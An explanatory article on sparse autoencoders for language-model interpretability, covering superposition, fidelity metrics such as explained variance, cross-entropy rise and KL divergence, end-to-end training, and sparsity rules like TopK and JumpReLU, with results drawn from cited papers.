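# Compression and fidelity as objectives for finding sparse autoencoder features

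## What a sparse autoencoder does and why its features are hard to judge

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal signals of a larger network, usually a language model, to break those signals into parts that a person can understand. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a trained network produces its outputs. It spread after *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applied it to small language models. A survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), covers 138 studies.

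Training adjusts an SAE to make a numerical objective as low as possible, and nobody specifies in advance which features it should find. People then inspect the features to decide whether they mean anything. This is slow, so researchers would like to rely more on the objective, or a better one, to judge the features.

### Neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a series of layers. At each layer it computes a list of d numbers for every token. This list, called the activation, is a point in d-dimensional space. In many layers each number is the output of one neuron, so the natural first way to interpret the network is to examine one neuron at a time.

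Trying to understand a language model by interpreting its neurons one at a time mostly fails. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, so we can infer little about the input from its firing.

The leading explanation is superposition. A network may benefit from representing far more features (properties of the input, such as being in Korean) than it has neurons. It can do this by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. Because there are more directions than dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles, and a single neuron helps represent many features.

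*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours. Suppose two neurons have to store amounts of red, green and blue. Red gets the direction (1, 0), green gets (−1/2, √3/2) and blue gets (−1/2, −√3/2), which makes three arrows at 120 degrees to each other. A colour is the sum of the three arrows, each scaled by its amount. The first neuron rises with red and falls with both green and blue, so it has no single meaning. Different colours can also land on the same point. A dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3) both land on (1/3, 0), because the three arrows sum to zero and adding an equal amount of each changes nothing. If colours never mix more than two of the three, which rules out white and salmon, each point belongs to exactly one colour.

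To read a colour back, one can take the dot product of the point with each arrow and replace negative results with zero (ReLU). Pure red gives 1, −1/2 and −1/2, which ReLU turns into the correct answer of 1, 0 and 0. Full red with full green gives 1/2, 1/2 and −1, which ReLU turns into the right colours at half strength. Full red with a faint green of 0.4 gives 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, so ReLU removes the green entirely. These errors are called interference, and they matter little as long as features rarely occur together.

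Networks can learn such arrangements on their own. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three, but when they were rarely active, it stored more than two, with some interference between them. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" what would carry over to real networks. Researchers have since become more confident that superposition occurs in real networks, though some doubt remains. Ivanitskiy and colleagues see ample evidence of it in trained models, while Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, leave open whether the hypothesis is true or merely useful.

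Superposition is probably not the only reason that single neurons respond to several features. Bricken and colleagues imagine a single on/off neuron and four features that never occur together, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the prediction loss is (3/4) ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Ordinary language-model training therefore favours a neuron that responds to two features, even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues had tried to train networks in which each neuron responds to one feature, and gave up partly for this reason.

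The remaining option is to take a trained network as it is and look for better directions in its activations. Principal component analysis, the standard statistical tool for finding directions in data, cannot do this because it returns at most as many directions as the data has dimensions.

### The autoencoder

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation x and computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

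where W_enc is a matrix of learned weights and b_enc a list of learned offsets. The result z has D entries, and D is usually much larger than d. Each entry is the value of one latent, and the latent is active, or fires, when that value is above zero. (Many papers say "feature" for this learned unit as well. "Latent" avoids confusion with whatever the network itself represents.) The decoder then computes

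x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

which is the reconstruction, an approximation of x. Every latent owns one column of W_dec, a direction in activation space. The reconstruction is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of its latent, plus a fixed offset. The directions together form the dictionary, and D is its width. Bricken and colleagues worked on a layer of 512 neurons and trained dictionaries from 512 to 131,072 latents wide.

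Training minimises a loss with two terms. In the standard form, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, also give, it is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_D|)

The squared error measures fidelity, or how closely the reconstruction matches the original. The other term is a sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much error to accept for a sparser code. The penalty keeps most latents at zero on any given input. Without it, a wide SAE could copy every activation exactly without explaining any of them. The average number of latents that fire per input is called L0.

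An optimiser can lower the penalty without making the latents any sparser. Halving every latent's value and doubling the length of every decoder direction halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues prevent this by fixing the length of every decoder direction. This is a small technicality, but it shows how readily an optimiser finds ways to lower a measure that are unrelated to the measure's purpose.

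The encoder also gives only a quick approximation of the sparsest code for an activation. Finding that code exactly is a hard search problem (NP-hard), so the encoder uses one matrix multiplication and a ReLU instead. Bricken and colleagues chose a simple encoder partly because a more powerful search might find features that the network itself, which runs no such search, cannot use.

Papers often call the dictionary a "basis" or an "overcomplete basis". A basis has exactly as many directions as the space has dimensions, and every point has exactly one set of coordinates in it. A dictionary with D larger than d has neither property, so different codes can produce the same activation, as with dark red and salmon in the plane. Mathematicians call such an oversized set a frame. Because the activations alone do not determine which code is right, the choice depends on a preference for sparse codes,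 which is an assumption about the network.

### Reading what makes a latent fire

The usual way to judge a latent is to collect passages of text on which it fires and look for what they share. Cunningham and colleagues did this with a latent that fires mostly on apostrophes. When they removed its contribution from the activation, the model got worse mainly at predicting "s" as the next token, as in "let's", which is consistent with the label "apostrophes". But two other latents fire on the apostrophes in words like "they'll" and "don't", so the label is inaccurate even though it seems sensible at first.

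Bricken and colleagues ran a more careful test. One annotator used a rubric to score latents and neurons, without knowing which was which, on how confident, consistent and specific an explanation he could give for their examples. The examples covered the whole range of activation strengths, because polysemantic neurons often seem to respond to only one thing if one reads just the passages that activate them most. Latents have the same weakness in milder form. For one latent that responds to Arabic script, 98% of the tokens are Arabic when it is strongly active, but only 25% are when it is barely active. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the annotator could not form a hypothesis about it. The median latent scored 12, and the team regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable.

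The gap is large, and the blinding makes it credible. However, the annotator was one of the paper's authors, and the sample was small, with 412 activation ranges across 162 latents and neurons. The team called the work labour-intensive and wrote that they trusted no metric more than human judgement.

Gradient descent, the procedure that trains an SAE, cannot use ratings like these. Each step requires calculating how a tiny change to each weight would change the objective. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) point out in *Interpretability as Compression* that a person's score is not differentiable, so it doesn't provide this information. The same is true of a language model's score. Ratings also vary with the rater's patience. Bricken and colleagues report latents that made no sense to them at first but became clear after a closer look.

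The size of some dictionaries also makes their features hard to judge. Sharkey and colleagues cite a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4, which would take a single full-time reader more than 130 years at one minute per latent. Work at this scale relies on numerical measures. For instance, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares dictionaries of different widths by plotting fidelity at L0 values of 80 and 160, measured on text held out from training.

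### Finding, naming and checking

"Judging features" covers several distinct tasks. Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network into decomposition (finding the parts), description (naming them) and validation (checking the names).

The Arabic-script latent went through all of these steps. It emerged from training on 8 billion activations, none of them labelled as Arabic. People read the passages on which it fires and then named it. To check the name, Bricken and colleagues wrote a separate rule that scores how likely a token is to belong to Arabic script. Such tokens make up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires. Setting the latent to zero made Arabic text harder for the network to predict. A second network, trained from a different random start, yielded a latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first. Few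 latents are checked this thoroughly, and the team acknowledges choosing ones that were easy to analyse. Most concepts, unlike Arabic script, can't be checked against a block of Unicode characters.

When a latent's description fails a check, a reader may have described a good latent badly, or the latent may be an awkward mixture that no good description fits. Researchers can't tell from the failed check alone whether to revise the description or the latent.

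An objective can take over the work of finding features, and in a sense it already has. It cannot name them, because squared error and sparsity contain no words. Language models can write labels instead, and a label score measures how well a label predicts where the latent fires. A computer can easily test a dictionary as a whole by replacing the real activations with reconstructions and checking whether the network still behaves as before, but this test doesn't show whether "Arabic script" is the right name for one latent. People could most plausibly hand over the job of judging whether a dictionary is any good, before anyone has named anything in it.

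### Training losses and selection rules

An objective can be used as a training loss or as a rule for choosing among trained SAEs. A training loss guides every weight update, so it must be differentiable and practical to compute at each step. For choosing among SAEs, the objective only has to give one number for each, so researchers can train several and keep the best.

Both compression and fidelity are needed to choose an SAE, because the training loss can't be used to choose its own settings. Researchers must set the width D and the penalty λ before training. Comparing final losses across values of λ doesn't help, because setting λ to zero removes the penalty, and a useless SAE that copies its input then gets the lowest loss. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore use a separate criterion to choose the settings. In an experiment on images of handwritten digits, they train SAEs with various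 widths and sparsities to the same reconstruction error, then select the one with the shortest description length, roughly the number of bits needed to transmit its code.

Human ratings could in principle be used to choose among trained SAEs, since selection needs no gradient, but rating takes too much labor for most purposes. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs for their benchmark, a suite of eight automated evaluations. Rating 160 latents from each would mean rating more than 32,000 latents. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number they could use the way test loss is used in ordinary machine learning, and found nothing satisfactory. Instead, they read latents, watched how often latents fired, tracked reconstruction error, and tried the method on toy data with known answers.

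### The trouble with proxies

Cunningham and colleagues suppose that every activation is a sparse sum of certain unknown vectors, the true features of the network. By their standard, a dictionary succeeds if each true feature has a dictionary direction close to it. Experimenters can measure this directly in synthetic data, where they have chosen the true features themselves. In a language model, nobody knows what the true features are or whether the network has a definite set of them, and Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether such a set exists.

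Because the quality of features is hard to judge directly, researchers use proxy metrics, usually fidelity and sparsity, that they hope track it. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that the standard objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, so whether an autoencoder recovers a particular structure must be tested separately.

An SAE could score perfectly on both reconstruction and sparsity and still offer no insight into the network. Karvonen and colleagues imagine an SAE of unlimited width in which exactly one latent fires on each input. With a separate latent for every activation it will ever receive, it would reconstruct each one perfectly with an L0 of 1, the lowest possible, but it would only be a lookup table. Nobody trains this SAE, but researchers move towards it when they improve both scores by widening the dictionary and cutting L0.

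An unreliable selection rule can also misdirect later research. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, observes that SAE designs improve through many small comparisons, such as testing a new penalty or activation function, with each winner becoming the starting point for later work. The small gains add up if the metric ranks SAEs reliably, but if it is noisy, researchers build on variants that won by luck and discard real improvements without noticing. A better metric would help with both problems. Sharkey and colleagues name description length as one candidate to replace sparsity, but add that perhaps no proxy will be sufficient.

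## Measuring how much of the model a reconstruction preserves

Researchers measure fidelity either by comparing the reconstruction with the original activation or by substituting it for that activation in the network and seeing how much the predictions change. The two measures often agree, but when they differ, the choice between them affects which SAE looks best.

### Comparing activations

The simplest measure is the squared error from the training loss, averaged over many tokens (mean squared error, or MSE). Its size depends on the scale of the activations. If a layer's activations and their reconstructions all double in length, the MSE quadruples, although the SAE is no worse than before. Raw MSE is therefore a poor way to compare layers or models. For this reason *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which trains an SAE on an image model, relies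 mainly on explained variance. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is

FVE = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation and both sums run over the same tokens. A perfect copy has an FVE of 1, and an SAE that outputs x̄ every time has an FVE of 0.

Both measures weight a direction by how much the activations vary along it, whether or not the network uses it. Suppose one direction has a variance of 100 and no later layer uses it, while another has a variance of 1 and determines the next word. An SAE that drops only the second direction still has an FVE of about 0.99.

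### Comparing predictions

To see the effect on predictions, researchers run the network up to the chosen layer, replace x with x̂, and let the remaining layers compute as usual. A language model's standard loss is cross-entropy (CE), the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The damage done by the SAE is the rise in this loss:

ΔCE = CE(x̂) − CE(x)

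In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on GPT-2 small, which had a loss of 3.139 on their test text. Replacing the model's activations with one ordinary SAE's reconstructions raised the loss by 0.145, equivalent to a drop of about 13.5% in the geometric mean probability of the correct token.

It is hard to say whether 0.145 is a lot. Many papers therefore compare the rise with the harm from ablating the activation, which usually means replacing it with zeros or with its average:

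loss recovered = (CE_ablated − CE(x̂)) / (CE_ablated − CE(x))

A score of 100% means that the SAE does not raise the loss, and 0% means that it is no better than ablation. The score depends heavily on the ablation method. For example, suppose that for two ordinary SAEs that Braun and colleagues trained on the same layer, replacing the activations with zeros would raise the loss by 7, and replacing them with their average would raise it by 2. These two baselines are invented for illustration, but the first two columns below are real.

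| L0 | Rise in loss | Loss recovered, zeros as baseline | Loss recovered, average as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69.4 | 0.145 | 97.9% | 92.8% |
| 42.8 | 0.228 | 96.7% | 88.6% |

The two SAEs look almost equally good when zeros are the baseline. If one paper reported the second SAE against zeros and another reported the first against the average, the second would score higher, 96.7% to 92.8%, even though it raises the loss more. The percentages rank SAEs reliably within one layer and one baseline, but they can't be compared between papers, or between layers where ablation raises the loss by different amounts. Reporting the rise in loss itself avoids this problem.

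Cross-entropy has a blind spot of its own, because it looks only at the token that came next. Suppose the original model gives that token a probability of 0.5 and gives two alternatives 0.4 and 0.1. If the reconstruction swaps the two alternatives, the loss on this token does not change at all, even though the model now makes a different prediction. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distributions:

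KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t) ln(p(t)/q(t))

p(t) is the probability that the original model gives to token t, and q(t) is the probability after the replacement. The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. In the example it is 0.4 ln 4 + 0.1 ln(1/4), or about 0.42.

### Why fidelity needs a cost

Without a sparsity constraint, an SAE that copies its input would also get a perfect score on all of these measures. Such an SAE has two latents for each entry xᵢ of the activation, ReLU(xᵢ) and ReLU(−xᵢ), and its decoder subtracts the second from the first to recover xᵢ exactly. The latents are the original entries split by sign, so if the neurons were polysemantic, the latents will be too.

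This SAE can be recognized by its L0 of about d, which is 768 in the layers of GPT-2 small that Braun and colleagues studied. They compared SAEs only at L0 values up to 300, reasoning that a useful code should be much smaller than the layer. Researchers usually train several SAEs with different sparsity settings and plot fidelity against L0. If one method has higher fidelity at every L0, it is better by this comparison. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much added fidelity justifies an extra active latent, which can't be determined from the plot.

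### Where the measures disagree

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, which accompanies Alibaba's 2026 release of SAEs for its Qwen3 language models, reports FVE and the rise in loss for each layer. For the two smaller models, it covers three sites in each layer: the output of the attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens; the output of the MLP sublayer, which processes each token separately; and the residual stream, the running total to which both add their results.

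In Qwen3-1.7B, FVE is substantial everywhere except in a 65,000-latent SAE on the attention output of layer 2. The rise in loss varies much more. SAEs on the residual stream and the MLP output preserve most of the model's performance in the first two layers, do markedly worse in layers 2 to 4, and then gradually improve towards the end of the network. Someone who checked only FVE would miss the problem in layers 2 to 4. Doubling L0 from 80 to 160 has little effect on FVE, averaged across layers, but generally reduces the rise in loss.

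An SAE with higher FVE does not necessarily preserve more of the model's performance. In Qwen3-4B, attention SAEs have high FVE and MLP SAEs in the middle layers have notably lower FVE, yet the MLP SAEs preserve performance better. The paper suggests that attention outputs carry relations between tokens that are harder to restore, which is plausible but untested.

### Training on the network's output

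If the goal is to preserve the network's behaviour, one could train the SAE on that directly. Braun and colleagues proposed this in 2024 and called it end-to-end training. They argued that an SAE has a limited number of latents and that squared error does not favour assigning them to directions the network uses. The SAE may instead learn patterns in the data that appear in the activations but hardly affect the output.

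Their method puts the SAE into the network, keeps the network's own weights fixed, and trains the SAE on

L_e2e = KL + φ (|z₁| + … + |z_D|)

where KL is the divergence between the outputs with and without the SAE, and φ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. Nothing in this loss requires x̂ to resemble x. Braun and colleagues saw a risk that the reconstruction would produce the right output by an unusual route, for example by exploiting some transformation in a later layer that the network normally uses for another purpose. A second version therefore adds a penalty on changes to later activations:

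L_e2e+ds = L_e2e + β/(L − l) · Σ ‖â⁽ᵏ⁾ − a⁽ᵏ⁾‖²

The SAE sits at layer l of a network with L layers, and the sum runs over the hidden layers after l. At each such layer k, a⁽ᵏ⁾ is the original activation and â⁽ᵏ⁾ is the activation with the SAE in place. The number β sets the weight of the penalty.

They trained all three kinds of SAE on GPT-2 small with dictionaries of 46,080 latents. At equal L0, both end-to-end versions raised the loss by less than 45% as much as ordinary SAEs did. Three SAEs from layer 6 that do similar damage show the difference in another way:

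| Trained to match | L0 | Latents still in use | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| the activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| the output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| the output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but the extra time does not explain the gap, because giving the ordinary SAEs a larger dictionary or twice the data made no noticeable difference to their results. The latents did not seem to become harder to understand either. When a language model wrote labels for about 200 latents per SAE, the labels for the third kind of SAE predicted when its latents fired as well as those for ordinary SAEs of similar L0.

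One objection is that the rise in loss was a way of checking SAEs, and a measure tends to become less useful as a check once people optimise it. Braun and colleagues reply that an explanation is better if it accounts for more of the network's performance, so optimising for this is right. Their results support this only in part. SAEs trained on the output alone had much worse reconstructions at every later layer, which suggests the network was reaching its usual answers by a different computation. Two such SAEs with different random starts also learned quite different features, whereas the other two kinds of SAE learned similar features each time. If many dictionaries produce the same output, matching the output cannot show which of them, if any, the network uses. The penalty on later layers fixes most of this while reducing performance only slightly, so the version with this penalty seems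 clearly preferable.

Later work found ways to get most of the benefit with less computation. End-to-end training must run the whole network at every step, and it cannot reuse stored activations to train several SAEs. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) estimates that for six SAEs on a middle layer, collecting activations could take up to 48 times as much computation as usual. Karvonen trained SAEs on squared error as normal and switched to an equal mix of squared error and KL divergence for only the last 25 million tokens, a small part of a typical run. This cut the rise in loss by 20–50%. On Google's language model Gemma-2-2B, using SAEs that keep exactly K latents active per token, the short fine-tune matched or beat full end-to-end training at K of 40, 80 and 160, but did worse at 20.

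Another option is to keep the finished SAE fixed and adapt the language model to it, which *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* does by making a small adjustment to the model's weights. The adjustment reduces the rise in loss by 30–55%, and on Gemma-2-2B it reaches the same loss as end-to-end training 3 to 20 times faster. The drawback is that researchers then interpret a slightly different model from the original.

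Karvonen found that once he had applied one of these repairs, a second brought little further gain. A rank-2 adapter, which is a very restricted change to the SAE's weights, gave more than half the benefit of his fine-tune. He concludes that SAEs trained on squared error share some easily corrected source of error. This counts against the original argument for end-to-end training. If such a small adjustment removes much of the excess loss, ordinary SAEs probably waste fewer latents on the wrong features than Braun and colleagues feared.

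A smaller rise in loss also did not reliably make the latents more useful. On SAEBench, Karvonen's fine-tuning made ReLU SAEs better at isolating known concepts in single latents and at changing one fact about an entity without affecting others, but worse at removing a spurious correlation from a classifier.

### Equal error, different information

All of these methods assign one number to a whole reconstruction, so they don't measure where the error falls. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and L0 but preserve different information.

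By information he means what a linear probe can read. A probe is a weighted sum of an activation's entries that someone fits to predict a property of the input, such as whether the text is in French. He uses ridge regression, which fits the probe while penalising large weights. Stack n activations as the rows of a matrix X and list the property's values in y. The fitted probe's predictions are then K_X y, where

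K_X = X(XᵀX + nρI)⁻¹Xᵀ

and ρ is the strength of the penalty. To test a reconstruction X̂, one fits a second probe to X̂ for the same property. The distortion is ‖K_X y − K_X̂ y‖², the squared difference between the two sets of predictions.

His construction uses two inputs, with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). Reconstruction A gets the first one wrong and returns (1.5, 0) and (0, 1). Reconstruction B gets the second wrong and returns (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). Both use one latent per input, so L0 is 1 for each, and each has a total squared error of 0.25.

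Suppose a property equals 1 on the first input and 0 on the second, and ρ is 0.5. A probe on the original activations gives the first input a weight of 1/(1 + 1) and so predicts 0.5, which falls short of 1 because of the penalty on weights. A probe on B also predicts 0.5, so B preserves this readout exactly. A probe on A predicts 1.5²/(1.5² + 1), about 0.69, which is a distortion of 0.037. For a property that equals 1 only on the second input, the results are reversed. Deshpande shows that such a pair exists for every positive penalty strength.

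Reconstruction A distorts the property by making it easier to predict, but doesn't lose it. Without the penalty on weights, both reconstructions would allow perfect predictions. In a starker case, two reconstructions have the same error but lose different information. Suppose each activation is (p, q), where p and q are unrelated and each is 1 or −1. One SAE returns (p, 0) and another returns (0, q). Both have a squared error of 1 on every token and need only one active latent, but the first loses q completely and the second loses p.

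Deshpande's remedy is to add the distortion to the training loss:

L = α‖X − X̂‖²/‖X‖² + γR + L_sparse

R is the distortion divided by the squared size of the original predictions, estimated on small groups of tokens. The properties y can be random lists of numbers, so the method needs no labelled data. Squared error has to stay in the loss because R is also zero when X̂ is a rotated copy of X. The network's later layers have fixed weights, so they can't adapt to the rotation the way a newly fitted probe can.

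He trained three pairs of SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, and the two SAEs in each pair differed only in whether the loss included R. The SAEs trained with R had 10.6–11.4% less distortion on fresh text and very slightly lower squared error. He had chosen γ in earlier runs as the smallest value that cut distortion by at least 10% while keeping squared error within 1%, so the size of the gain partly reflects that rule. Out of thousands of random properties, about two thirds were preserved better, about a tenth were preserved worse, and the rest showed no clear difference.

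The benefit of the better readouts is less clear. On ordinary text, the KL divergence between the network's output and the original model's was 1–3% lower with the new SAEs in place than with the ordinary ones. But accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower on prompts where GPT-2 has to pick the right one of two names, which the original model does correctly 99.7% of the time. In a single pair of SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, probes limited to five latents were slightly worse at detecting known concepts with the new SAE. Deshpande accepts that readable information, network behaviour and clean latents are separate properties.

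The method may be more promising when researchers know what they want to preserve. In a synthetic test, Deshpande set the training loss to favour a chosen family of weak signals. This reduced distortion for that family by 25% relative to ordinary training, with no visible increase in squared error. But it requires choosing in advance what counts as fidelity, which is hard when the SAE is meant to discover unknown features.

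### The error that remains

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) gives reasons to doubt that larger dictionaries will eventually remove the error altogether and make these choices unnecessary. It starts from an earlier finding by Leo Gao and colleagues that squared error falls with dictionary width along a power law, but towards a constant above zero.

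To find out what this remainder consists of, they took existing SAEs for the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and used linear regression to predict each SAE's error, x − x̂, from the activation x. Across most layers, the regression explained 70–95% of the variation in the error's squared length and 15–72% of the variation in the error vector itself, which should not be possible if the error were unstructured noise. SAE reconstructions are systematically too short, by about 10% in the Gemma SAEs, which could explain part of this predictability. But the predicted error would then point along x, and the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5. Wider SAEs also had high error on largely the same tokens as narrow ones.

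The regression divides the error into a linear part, which it can predict from x, and the nonlinear part that remains. In the middle layers, the linear part shrinks as the dictionary grows, presumably because wider SAEs learn features that narrower ones missed. The nonlinear part stays roughly constant there at a given L0, even across dictionaries of very different widths, though it falls somewhat in some other layers. When Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a slower algorithm that searches more carefully for the code, total unexplained variance fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear part barely changed.

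The nonlinear part of the error seems to contain fewer undiscovered features than the linear part. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of the error from one existing SAE. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the other, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. These differences are small and come from the error of only one SAE, so they are weak evidence at best.

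The network does use the information in the nonlinear part of the error. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, the loss recovered roughly in proportion to the part's size. Wes Gurnee had reported in 2024 that reconstructions raise the loss more than random changes of the same length do. Engels and colleagues cite two follow-up studies which found that this effect disappears if the random change points along the difference between two real activations. So SAE errors are probably not uniquely harmful, but they do remove information the network uses.

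If the pattern in the middle layers continues to larger dictionaries, the fidelity an SAE can reach at a given L0 is limited, however wide the SAE is. Allowing more latents to fire reduces the nonlinear part but makes the code less sparse. Engels and colleagues suggest that researchers look for penalties other than sparsity.

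## Sparsity as a stand-in for simplicity

Researchers penalise active latents because they assume that only a few of a network's many features are present in any one activation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, give the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C", "noun" and a few others. Thousands of other features would be absent. If this assumption is right, a code that lists only the features present will be short, which is a reason to look for short codes. Short codes are also easier to read, since there are only 40 active latents to inspect, for example, instead of 768 neurons.

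Some mathematics supports using sparsity as a stand-in for simplicity. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2014) cites a 2003 proof by David Donoho and Michael Elad that a point has a unique sparsest code if the code uses few enough directions and no two directions in the dictionary are too similar. However, the theorem takes the dictionary as given. An SAE also has to learn its dictionary, and sparsity is a much less reliable guide to which dictionary is right.

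### How each method limits the active latents

For each latent i, the encoder first computes a pre-activation aᵢ, the i-th entry of W_enc x + b_enc. Training methods differ in how they turn pre-activations into latent values.

The standard SAE applies ReLU, which keeps every positive pre-activation, and relies on the L1 penalty, λ Σ|zᵢ|, to push most pre-activations below zero during training. The penalty is meant to reduce the number of active latents, but it grows with the size of each value, so it also makes the active latents too small. This side effect is called shrinkage. Suppose a feature is present with strength m, and one latent has exactly the right direction, of length 1. The loss is then (m − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = m − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the best value for a feature of strength 1 is 0.8, and a feature of strength 0.1 disappears. Even a perfect dictionary therefore gives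 reconstructions that are too weak. According to *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026), gated SAEs avoid shrinkage by computing whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires.

TopK removes the penalty and instead keeps the k largest pre-activations for each token, setting the rest to zero. The researcher therefore chooses L0 directly, and no penalty shrinks the remaining values. Makhzani and Frey introduced the rule for images, and Leo Gao and colleagues applied it to language models in 2024. Latents outside the top k receive no training signal and may never fire. To address this, Makhzani and Frey started at k = 100 and gradually lowered it to 15. Later SAEs usually add a small auxiliary loss to revive dead latents.

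TopK gives every token the same number of latents, however complicated the token is. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) instead uses BatchTopK, which keeps the B × K largest pre-activations across a batch of B tokens, so K is only the average number per token. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces this selection, because the code for one token shouldn't depend on the other tokens in the batch.

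JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold τᵢ. The latent's value is its pre-activation aᵢ if that is above τᵢ, and zero otherwise. A tiny change in a threshold usually changes no latent's value, so the true gradient is useless for learning thresholds. Training instead uses an artificial gradient when a pre-activation is close to its threshold. JumpReLU still needs a sparsity penalty. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use one based on tanh, which levels off for large values, so it comes closer to counting active latents and does little to shrink strong ones.

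The table shows the result of applying each rule to two invented tokens in an SAE with four latents. TopK keeps two latents for each token, and BatchTopK keeps an average of two per token. The JumpReLU thresholds for the four latents are 1.0, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5.

| Rule | Token with pre-activations 2.0, 0.9, 0.6, −0.5 | Token with pre-activations 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.0, 0.9, 0.6, 0 | 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0 |
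| TopK | 2.0, 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.4, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK | 2.0, 0.9, 0.6, 0 | 0.8, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU | 2.0, 0.9, 0.6, 0 | 0, 0.4, 0, 0 |

For the second token, BatchTopK keeps the 0.8 and drops the 0.4, while JumpReLU does the opposite, because the first latent has a high threshold and the second a low one.

### Reading the sparsity–fidelity curve

Whichever rule they use, researchers have to choose how sparse the code should be, and they usually do this by plotting fidelity against L0. They can then compare the fidelity of different methods at the same L0, or the number of active latents each method needs for the same fidelity. Braun and colleagues' end-to-end SAE needed fewer than half as many active latents as an ordinary SAE to reach the same fidelity.

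The curve shows the best fidelity a method reached at each L0, but it cannot show which L0 is right. Fidelity generally keeps rising as more latents fire, so the curve has no peak, and where it seems to bend can depend on how the axes are scaled. Many papers therefore treat L0 as a matter of taste and compare methods across a range of values, assuming that higher fidelity at the same L0 means a better SAE.

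Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested that assumption on synthetic data and found that it fails. They generated activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained SAEs with different values of L0. The SAE recovered the features exactly at L0 = 11, but at L0 = 5 every latent was a mixture of several features. They then built an SAE by hand from the true features and limited it to L0 = 5. Its squared error was 4.88, against 2.73 for the trained SAE, so the correct dictionary would look worse on a sparsity–fidelity plot.

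### Too few or too many active latents

A simpler experiment shows where the mixtures come from. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used five features, each active 40% of the time, so that two were active on average. One, f₀, tended to occur with each of the other four. They initialized an SAE with the correct features and trained it at an L0 of 1.8, slightly too low. Training moved the SAE away from the correct solution, and the latents for the other four features each took on some of f₀'s direction. When f₀ tended not to occur with the other features, their latents took on a negative amount of its direction. When f₀ was uncorrelated with them, the latents did not mix features.

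An SAE with too few active latents has to leave some features out, and it can reduce the error by estimating them from the latents that do fire. Suppose f₁ occurs alone 40% of the time and together with f₂ another 40%, both with strength 1, and only one latent may fire. If that latent points along f₁, the error is 0 when f₁ is alone and 1 when both are present, or 0.4 on average. If it points along 0.6f₁ + 0.4f₂, the errors are about 0.31 and 0.08, and the average falls to 0.15, even though the latent now represents neither feature.

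Negative correlations may do more harm in language models, because most topics are unrelated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry could acquire a meaningless negative component of "Harry Potter".

Setting L0 too high also produces mixtures, but it does less damage. At L0 = 18 in the larger synthetic test, many latents were still correct. The damage is also easier to undo. SAEs that started at an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 during training recovered the right features, while those that started at 2 and went up to 11 kept many wrong ones. This is a second reason to lower L0 during training, besides avoiding the dead latents that concerned Makhzani and Frey.

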